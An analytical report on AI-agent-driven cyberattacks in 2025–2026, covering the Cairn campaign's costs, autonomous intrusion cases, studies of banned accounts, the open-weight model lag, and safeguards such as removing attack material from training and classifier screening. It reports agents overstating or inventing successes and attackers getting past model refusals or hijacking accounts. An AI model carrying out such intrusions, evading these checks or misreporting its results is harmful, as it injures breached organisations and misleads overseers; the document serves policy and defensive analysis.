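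These round figures give a success rate of about 8 per cent (100/1,200), a cost of about $4 per attempt ($5,000/1,200) and a cost of $50 per breach ($5,000/100). The $50 includes the eleven failed attempts per breach, but it covers only tokens, not servers or the operator's time.

A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them add up to 2,300 hours, or more than three months. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, so on average four or five of the eventual successes must have been under way at any moment, along with an unknown number of failures, and a person would have had to hire a team to do the same work.

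The cost per attempt is far below the $85 for each of the AI Security Institute's full range attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, and closer to the $1.19 for each attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reuters reports that the campaign seemed to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code can also run with a DeepSeek model, as it did in Yu and colleagues' trial, so an open-weight model may have done most or all of the work.

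The count of breaches is less certain than the count of attempts. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident to Reuters, and Cummins was investigating one, but the other victims did not reply. Most of the 100 or so breaches therefore seem to rest on what the agents posted to their boards, and agents often overstate their success. A modest number of false reports would not change the picture much:

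| | As reported | If a quarter of the breaches were false |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 75 |
| Success rate | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Cost per attempt | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Cost per breach | $50 | $67 |

The 8 per cent also applies only to sites that the operator had already checked were working shops with plenty of visitors. Such sites may be better defended than the average website, or they may be easier to break into because they run more software, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

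Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took in the breaches. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site carried only product support information. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran argues that a price of $50 "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". He is right about the costs, but the campaign is profitable only if an average breach brings in more than $50, and a site with only product support information may be worth less. Nobody has published what this operator earned.

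### Whether the Cairn operator was a non-expert

Some of the evidence points to a beginner. The instructions were short, the agents needed almost no supervision, and leaving 14 control pages open to the public was a basic mistake. Fagerland told Reuters that the agents' methods were "not script kiddie stuff", meaning not the work of someone who runs attack programs they don't understand. But he was describing the agents, and a script kiddie could be in charge of very capable ones.

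The way the operator organised the work suggests more expertise. Fagerland found signs of extensive automation in how the agents received their tasks. The operator, or a program the operator had set up, listed more than a thousand suitable shops, screened them and distributed the work across the 14 pages. The instructions also specified which kinds of break-in the operator preferred, which takes some knowledge of the options. The operator apparently aimed to keep hold of shops' payment systems and make money from them later, which suggests an experienced criminal. An agent could have written the pipeline, but the operator still had to think of building one and recognise when it was working.

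It isn't clear whether the operator was one person, since Reuters describes a single hacker and *Inside Cairn* refers to a group. The operator probably already knew how to run a criminal business online, whatever their skill at breaking into websites. The campaign is good evidence that agents can multiply what such a person gets done. It is much weaker evidence of what agents add for people who could do nothing before, because a novice with the same scaffold would still need a list of targets and a way to profit from them.

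The other open pages show that one operator stole a large collection of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. All the operators seemed to want money. *Inside Cairn* found no obvious sign of state-sponsored activity, but assumes that state hackers know how to protect their control pages.

### How much automation leaves to people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

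Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion campaign. These figures measure labour, which is a poor guide to skill. People chose the targets and built the scaffold that let Claude Code carry out the attacks, and building it may well have taken more expertise than everything the agent did afterwards. A novice with enough time to do the remaining 10 to 20 per cent might still have lacked the skill.

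The agent also sometimes reported login details it had invented, or presented public information as a secret it had extracted. A novice could catch invented login details by trying them. But recognising that a supposedly secret document is public takes knowledge of the subject, which a state intelligence operation has and a beginner usually lacks.

Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The Cairn campaign, a year later, partly supports this. It covered about 40 times as many targets as the espionage campaign, and its operator could download the kind of scaffold that the espionage group had to build. But its targets were shopping sites, so the two success rates aren't comparable, and nothing suggests that the Cairn agents could have got into the organisations the espionage group targeted.

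In November 2026, Google reported an attack with no human involvement during the intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider move by attackers from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and used it without waiting for approval. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking based on comments in their code, but did not name a group or a state.

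Which attack counts as the first depends on how much human involvement is allowed. Anthropic had called the 2025 espionage campaign the first documented large-scale attack without substantial human intervention. Fagerland had described the Cairn agents in October as completing intrusions from start to finish on their own. Google's claim is stricter than Anthropic's because it excludes even occasional human decisions, but it is hard to see how it differs from Fagerland's description.

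A system described as "fully automated" can still have a human operator. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google places the current threat at its "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is consistent with "fully automated" if the operator sets the system up and then leaves it alone. Somebody still built the system, paid for or stole access to the models, and presumably decided what to do with the results.

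Nothing published about the case establishes how skilled that person was. The files included an instruction on where to enter access keys. The builder may have written it for other people, who could have been far less skilled. Or a model may have written it for the builder, who may then have needed little skill. In its report, Google refers to a "low barrier to entry" and expects such systems to spread, which is a forecast about future users.

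The attack was also easy to trace. Otto notes that tools of this kind give up stealth for speed and leave obvious evidence. That would matter against an organisation with a security team, though it may not against a neglected website.

The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* cites Politico's observation that in earlier attacks, AI systems often needed skilled hackers to guide them or fix their mistakes. By late 2026, some attacks no longer needed this help, but people were still involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that attackers still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

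### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how common unskilled attackers are. The largest attempt to describe a whole population comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious security activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The score has three components:

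| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The user's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection, plus outside intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how easily the product used could automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues also compared technical sophistication, one component of the score, with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in sophistication account for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest.

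They conclude that a user's skill poorly predicts how much an AI model helps them, and that more people are moving into dangerous activities without becoming more skilled. If so, agents have already weakened the link between expertise and risk, but the figures are not strong enough to establish this.

The rise from 33 to 56 per cent may partly reflect changes in which accounts entered the study. Guru and colleagues studied only some of the accounts Anthropic had banned, choosing those with enough detail to classify the activity. Suppose the first half contained 100 accounts of medium risk or higher and 200 of low risk, or 33 per cent. If Anthropic then began stopping crude misuse earlier, and only 79 low-risk accounts left enough detail to study, the share would rise to 56 per cent with no increase in dangerous accounts. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed,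 but point out that the mix of activity also changed, with more requests that implied the user was already inside somebody's network and fewer for building attack tools. This is some evidence of a real change, although new detection methods could also have altered the mix.

The scoring rules could also have raised the share. An account gets more points for using a coding agent than for using a chatbot, because an agent can automate the work. If the same people made the same requests but switched from chatbots to agents during the year, their scores would rise. The effect is probably small, since Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between users of different products. About 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

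Grading errors may also distort the correlation. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and the tools used in their sessions. An agent chooses many of the tools in its sessions, so a novice may get too high a grade because of the model's skill. An expert who writes terse prompts might get too low a grade. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation. If they made up 40 per cent of the variation in both the sophistication grade and the rest of the score, a true correlation of about 0.47 would appear as 0.28.

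Selection can hide a relationship even when every grade is correct. The invented example below has 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers. The company catches only a tenth of the skilled attackers doing dangerous work, because they hide well, and half of everyone else.

| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Doing dangerous work | 60 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Caught | 26 | 50 |
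| Caught, doing dangerous work | 6 (23%) | 10 (20%) |

Skilled attackers are three times as likely to be dangerous as unskilled ones overall, but there is hardly any difference among those who are caught. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's detection works like this, but the accounts it misses are unlikely to be a random sample.

The score also doesn't measure success. Its impact component includes potential consequences, and the other two components concern the user, the product and the request. A beginner and an expert who ask for equally dangerous help can therefore get similar scores, even if only the expert can use the answer. The score can't measure uplift either, because it doesn't compare what a user achieved with what they would have achieved without AI, but the study treats it as a guide to how much the model helped.

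The study is more useful as a description of ordinary misuse. In the period covered, about 69 per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, and only 54 of the 832 (6.5 per cent) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts.

Guru and colleagues expect the scaffold to become the main difference between attackers. Their chief example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100 although its range of activities resembled that of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They argue that the group stood out because its scaffold let the agent link those activities together. One extreme case is weak evidence for a general rule, and free scaffolds like Cairn undermine their prediction because novices can download them too.

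### Evidence that skill still matters

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published two months after Anthropic's study, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about skill. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected logs that attackers had left exposed on their own machines and found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could accomplish with AI. Novices produced malware that worked but did little and was hard to improve. Skilled users built sophisticated systems that could find new weaknesses or carry out whole attacks.

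Both findings can be right, because the researchers measured different things. Anthropic mainly scored what people asked for and what might follow from it, while Talos examined what people had built. Unskilled people may now attempt much the same things as skilled ones and still get worse results. The trials of AI for security tasks are consistent with that. Novices in the student competition often wrote poor prompts, and the best score in the penetration-testing trial came from someone working without AI.

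Talos's conclusion has weaknesses too. It is a judgement from a collection of cases, without a score or a count of how many attackers of each type succeeded. The researchers also judged skill and results from the same logs, so an impressive system could have led them to rate its owner as skilled. Much of the work they describe was building software over many sessions, where expertise may help more than it does in running a finished scaffold against a website.

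Some attackers don't fit into either group. Talos describes one who was experienced at running bulk email systems but had limited programming skill, and says AI greatly extended his reach. The Cairn operator may have been similar. People who know the criminal side of the work but are close to novices technically could gain more from agents than complete beginners do, because they already know what they want, can tell whether it is working, and lack only the technical ability that an agent supplies.

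### What the records leave out

Public reports rarely cover failed attempts, because companies report breaches and researchers write about attackers who had some success. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Such reports therefore describe many novices who succeeded and few who quickly gave up.

The few available counts suggest that failure is common. In the Cairn campaign, eleven attempts failed for every one that worked. One attacker Talos studied had a list of 9,180 addresses but had collected files from only 54 targets, or 0.6 per cent. His program worked through addresses in bulk, whereas Cairn's agents could spend a day on a single site, so the difference in success rates may reflect effort more than skill. Google found a similar pattern after the makers of a widely used programming language issued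 urgent fixes in October 2026. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably AI-generated.

Careful attackers are missing for a different reason, which is that the logs leaked through attackers' mistakes. OALABS got its logs because an attacker ran his agents on a server he did not fully control, NorForge because operators left pages open, and Talos because people exposed their own files. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the Talos logs as coming from hackers of all skill levels, so experts make such mistakes too. But if beginners make them more often, leaked logs will overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that beginners carry out.

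Account records have a different gap. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own models, so someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine never appears in its data, and an attacker using a stolen account may appear as the account's legitimate owner. Anthropic argues in its September report that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it. This makes non-experts harder to identify, because investigators used to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of the attack.

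It is hardest to establish what the same people would have done without AI. Unskilled attackers have long used programs that others wrote, and they can buy stolen passwords. The man in the 14-company case clearly depended on the agent for the breaches in the logs. Without it, he might have breached nobody, or bought ready-made tools and breached three companies, or fourteen different ones. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible and estimates it case by case from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Without a comparison group, these estimates depend on expert judgment.

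The trials fill part of this gap. Almost nobody in RAND's trial finished the harder attack chains, so a similarly unskilled person would probably not have worked out 14 separate intrusions alone. Large uplift is therefore the most likely explanation of the June case, provided the researchers judged the attacker's skill correctly. This reasoning is weaker for the Cairn operator, who might have run a smaller campaign with conventional tools.

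Internet-wide counts of attacks avoid the problem of selected cases, but they can't separate novices from experts. Google recorded 22 software weaknesses in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew of them, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but one month is a short period, and better detection could also raise the count. Even if AI explains the whole increase, it could come from skilled attackers working faster rather than from novices.

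## How access to scaffolds spreads

Most of the attackers whose logs surfaced in 2026 installed a commercial product, downloaded a free scaffold or took over somebody else's copy instead of building their own agents. The difficulty of those steps partly determines how many other people could do the same.

A commercial coding agent includes both a scaffold and a model. Someone who downloads only a published scaffold or an open-weight model must find the other component separately. Someone who steals an account gets access to whatever its owner was paying for.

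### Four ways to get an agent

| Route | Money | Setting up | Account | What has made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial coding agent | Subscription or payment by use | One program to install | In the user's name | Model and tools come ready to use |
| Published scaffold | Free, apart from the model | Install it and connect a model | Usually one with a model provider | Anyone can copy a specialist's design |
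| Open-weight model | Hardware or a hosting company's fee | Easy through a host, hard at home | None on the user's own hardware | Lower prices and stronger models |
| Stolen or resold account | A seller's price, or nothing | Little | Somebody else's | More accounts and installations to steal |

Commercial coding agents demand the least of a beginner. In exchange, the company can watch for misuse and close the account.

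A published scaffold saves its users the design work, which can take specialists months. Some scaffolds run on commercial products. The OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes an open-source tool that directs coding agents through the stages of a penetration test. The entry classifies the tool as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm from it. A person who already has Claude Code can add such a tool at little cost, but the requests still go to the model's provider, which may notice them.

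Open-weight models can be used without going through a provider, but large ones are hard to run at home. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill about 550 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. Most novices would therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which could also watch for misuse.

Price is less of an obstacle. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on security tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Refusals are also rarer. The Decoder reports that in government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

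Stolen accounts are most useful to people who cannot pay or don't want a company to know who they are. The attacker in the 14-company case regularly took over other people's installations of Claude Code. As more people install coding agents, attackers have more installations to take over. But the owner or the provider can cut off a stolen account at any time, and a buyer has no guarantee of getting the model the seller advertised. Nobody seems to have published how much misuse goes through stolen accounts.

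No route provides the judgement to choose a target, redirect an agent that has stalled or recognise a false report of success.

### What experienced testers use

The best figures on which tools people choose come from a survey that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026 alongside their penetration-testing trial. The survey received 167 valid responses from people with a median of three years' experience in penetration testing. In the previous 12 months, 159 of the respondents had used AI for such work.

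| Main AI tool | Share of the 159 users |
|---|---|
| General coding agents, such as Claude Code | 54.1% |
| Agents made for penetration testing | 21.4% |
| Customised agent workflows | 15.7% |
| Chatbots | 8.8% |

Over half of these practitioners relied mainly on a product that beginners can also install, and fewer than one in six relied on their own workflow. This fits the tests in which general coding agents matched or outperformed specialist security scaffolds. Access to a special tool is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between these practitioners and novices.

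Among the AI users, 86.8 per cent said they still had to intervene: 69.2 per cent at key decisions, 14.5 per cent frequently and 3.1 per cent continuously. About three quarters said they checked the AI's output substantially before acting on it. Even among the 60 people who usually gave the agent a goal and left the planning to it, 46 still had to intervene.

The 86.8 per cent probably overstates how much skill an attacker needs. Some testers intervene to keep the agent within the systems they have permission to test, which a criminal doesn't need to do. When Yu and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an AI that could do all the technical work, 85 per cent still wanted a person involved, most often to control risks and boundaries.

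Yu and colleagues advertised the survey in public cybersecurity communities and relied on people to pass it on, without paying anyone. People keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, so the 95 per cent who used it (159 of 167) may overstate adoption across the profession. About 96 per cent of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available products and rules differ from those elsewhere. All the respondents had some experience, so the survey can't show how many novices use these tools.

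### Why downloads are a poor guide to capable users

Larger usage figures measure activity rather than the number of users. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, reported that one host of open models was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. In Yu and colleagues' trial, two participants' agents each used about 500 million tokens in eight hours. If each person used that many tokens a day, 40 trillion would serve 80,000 people, but if each used a million, it would serve 40 million.

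Download counts can exceed the number of users, because automated systems often download a program afresh each time they run and one person may install it on several machines. Stars on a code-sharing site such as GitHub are an even weaker measure of use, because people can give them as bookmarks without installing anything.

A scaffold's download count is of little use for estimating how many people can do serious work with it. Suppose a scaffold has 100,000 downloads. If automated systems made 70,000 of them and each real user downloaded it three times, 10,000 people have it. If a third of those people try it on a serious task and a fifth of those succeed, there are about 670 capable users. These proportions are invented, and others would give a very different answer.

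Counting downloads or users can also understate a tool's importance. One download is enough to attack a thousand websites, and the operator behind the Cairn campaign would add almost nothing to a count of users. A better measure would be the share of new users who complete a task they could not do before, which requires tracking the users as well as the software.

### The open-weight lag in late 2026

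Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they release them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes such a model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

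This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If an equally competitive model appeared every 90 days, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average about 109, or three and a half months. That is close to the four-month average in the table, so the two figures are more consistent than they seem.

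| Source | Period | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Security ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Three security ranges | About 5 months |

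The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also puts the lag at about four months, based on a trend fitted to METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open model can. If the closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the open one can complete tasks of about 7 hours.

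The lag between closed and open-weight models seems to be longer in security. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Mythos came out. Kimi reached this level even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training, according to The Next Web.

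*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

There are also reasons to think the lag is shorter. AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not look for the setup that suited them best. A criminal might get better results from them with a well-designed scaffold, just as one improved a weaker model's results in Booz Allen's test.

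### How long a restriction can last

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly limits how long a company or government can keep abilities from others by restricting a closed model. Suppose a developer releases a new model only to selected customers in January, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears in June. The restriction has kept those abilities from everyone else for five months. Extending the restriction until December will do little to stop anyone who can run the open-weight model.

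Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open-weight GLM-5.3 later reached the same level. Barry's estimate is consistent with that, since six to seven months before late October is late March to late April. GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month by late October, so on this reckoning the restriction delayed open access to that level of capability by perhaps five months.

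AISI describes those months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A developer can also restrict each new model to selected defenders, which would keep them a few months ahead for as long as the lag lasts. But they would have to finish a round of repairs every few months, and many organisations take longer than that to install an ordinary update.

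Restricting access to a closed model can also hinder some users even after open-weight models catch up. A beginner who can install Claude Code but can't set up a trillion-parameter model loses the easiest way to use an agent. This protection weakens as hosting companies offer open-weight models through the same coding agents, as in Yu and colleagues' trial, where Claude Code ran with a DeepSeek model.

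A ban on publishing model weights would lengthen the lag only if all the leading developers complied. Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban covering only American developers would have removed Ergo, which is 177 days behind, but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 93 days behind.

### Who gains most

Researchers still disagree about whether this spread favours novices, skilled attackers or defenders. RAND's retest of its security challenges suggested that agents put attacks within reach of novices. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* emphasises skilled attackers. It argues that organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that few people can carry out a sophisticated attack and that each has time for only a few targets. A company with 50 employees has been fairly safe because experts had more worthwhile targets.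 An agent could change that even if it did only the slowest parts of the work and a person stayed in charge.

The Cairn campaign used roughly $50 in tokens per breach. It fits Irregular's argument well because the campaign's operator was probably an experienced criminal. Irregular sells security testing, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the campaign is independent evidence.

Ee, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, expect the benefits to reach different groups in turn. The future systems they consider could run campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction, with the skill of a top criminal group. They suggest that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, at first only for the United States and China and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. In their illustrative timeline, countries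 such as Russia and North Korea, and perhaps organised criminals, gain access one to three years later. Technically adept individuals with a few thousand dollars gain access three to seven years after the first systems.

On this view, novices benefit last. The forecast may be too slow, because it assumes that security abilities double every eight months, and AISI later estimated 4.7 months. The Cairn campaign, which used only about $5,000 worth of tokens, shows that individuals can make heavy use of weaker systems long before the strongest ones become cheap. It does not show that the last stage has arrived, because the shops were not well-defended networks.

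Part of the dispute is about what to count. In this invented example, agents let each novice make two successful attacks a month and each skilled attacker make 40:

| | People | Attacks each, before | Attacks each, after | Ratio | Extra attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | Undefined | 2,000 |
| Skilled attackers | 50 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 1,800 |

Novices have the largest proportional increase in attacks, skilled attackers have the largest increase per person, and the two groups add nearly the same number of attacks. With 500 active novices instead of 1,000, skilled attackers would account for most of the increase. Nobody knows how many novices are active, because download counts and closed accounts don't measure this. The total also doesn't account for severity, and skilled attackers probably choose more valuable targets.

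Defenders can use the same agents, but they have to protect everything. If each of 100 machines has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a usable weakness, an attacker will find at least one about 63 per cent of the time. If defenders use agents to cut the chance to 0.1 per cent per machine, that falls to about 10 per cent. Irregular is right that an attacker needs only one weak point, but cheap, thorough checking can still help defenders a great deal if they repair what it finds.

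Ee and colleagues expect attackers to gain more at first but think the balance could favour defenders in the long run. Attackers can tolerate an unreliable tool, whereas a defender's mistake may shut down a hospital's computers. They worry most about organisations with old software and few security staff, such as local utilities, which struggle to follow even current advice.

Lambert, who writes about open models, is more sceptical of such warnings, although he does not discuss this report. A few weeks before his October article, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm, but that is a short time for harm to become visible. The Cairn campaign began on 25 September, so it was probably already under way when he wrote,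 but it was not yet public.

After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software, and thinks "fine" may understate the turbulence. He also notes that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one step towards harm. His example comes from *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

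An attacker would still have to reach victims and profit from the access, which favours experienced criminals over novices. For defenders, timing matters more than cost. A software maker can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but that won't protect an organisation that waits months to install it.

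## Safeguards and their costs

An attacker using an AI agent needs a capable model, a provider that will answer the requests (unless the model runs on the attacker's own hardware) and a target with a usable weakness. Companies and governments have tried to intervene at each of these points. Nearly every safeguard also hinders people who mean no harm, and several stop working once an attacker switches to an open-weight model.

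### Removing attack material from training

A developer can't supervise an open-weight model after releasing it, so Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability beforehand. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this ability had grown steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

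Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the step meant to reduce its hacking skills. The models had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
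|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), and an attacker could compensate by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 54 to 43 per cent. Five attempts with the released model would then succeed more often than three with the other version. In practice, the released model probably can't do some tasks however many attempts it gets.

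Moonshot designed and ran the test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the other version is not public. They can test the released model, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new cyber ranges. Martin (2026) adds in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the model refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

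According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said it had met this aim because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead. But the developers of closed models can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model can therefore greatly extend what unsupervised people can do, even if it isn't the best model available.

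The removal also leaves defenders with a slightly weaker tool. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Attackers can modify the weights or choose another model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored higher on Moonshot's test than the released Kimi model.

### Blocking requests

A company that runs its own model can check what users ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests and also screen requests with classifiers. Guru and colleagues report that on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks prohibited activity such as ransomware development as the request comes in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it sent some risky security and biology requests to an older model,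 Claude Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request is sent to the older model still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

Safeguards may reduce a model's performance on ordinary work only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable scored 74.6 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. The company gives only Mythos's scores for its two security benchmarks, where the safeguards probably reduce performance much more.

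Evidence on whether blocking stops attackers is mixed. Refusals slowed some people in RAND's trial, but the attacker in the 14-company case encountered very few. He mainly used an older model, so his experience is a poor guide to how well current models block attacks. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 also got past the safeguards in place at the time.

Stricter blocking would also hinder authorised testers, because they and attackers ask for similar things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be a developer who wants to fix them, or a thief who copied the code from a company he plans to rob. The request doesn't show whether the user has permission or what he will do with the results. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made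 good-faith security work harder.

Legitimate users also far outnumber attackers, so even an accurate check will mostly stop legitimate users. In a hypothetical example, attackers run 1,000 of 100,000 security sessions. A check on single requests flags 95 per cent of the attackers' sessions and 5 per cent of the rest. A second check examines each flagged session as a whole and confirms the flag for 80 per cent of the attackers' sessions and 2 per cent of the others.

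| | Attackers' sessions | Legitimate sessions | Legitimate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All security sessions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| Flagged by the check on single requests | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| Still flagged after the check on the whole session | 760 | 99 | 12% |

With the first check alone, the company would stop about five legitimate users for every attacker. With both checks, it would stop about one legitimate user for every eight attackers, but the second check would let through 190 attackers whom the first had caught.

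An agent's later actions in a session may show whether it is being used to repair a flaw or to copy files from somebody else's network. This is the main reply to the claim that a company must either refuse broadly or let attackers in. Guru and colleagues found some support for it in Anthropic's banned accounts. The most common activities were about equally frequent among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts, but several activities that usually follow a break-in were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole group. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions as well as single requests.

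Even watching a whole session may not reveal whether the user is an attacker or an authorised penetration tester, since both move through networks after breaking in. And by the time a session looks suspicious, the agent may already have done some damage.

### Verifying who is asking

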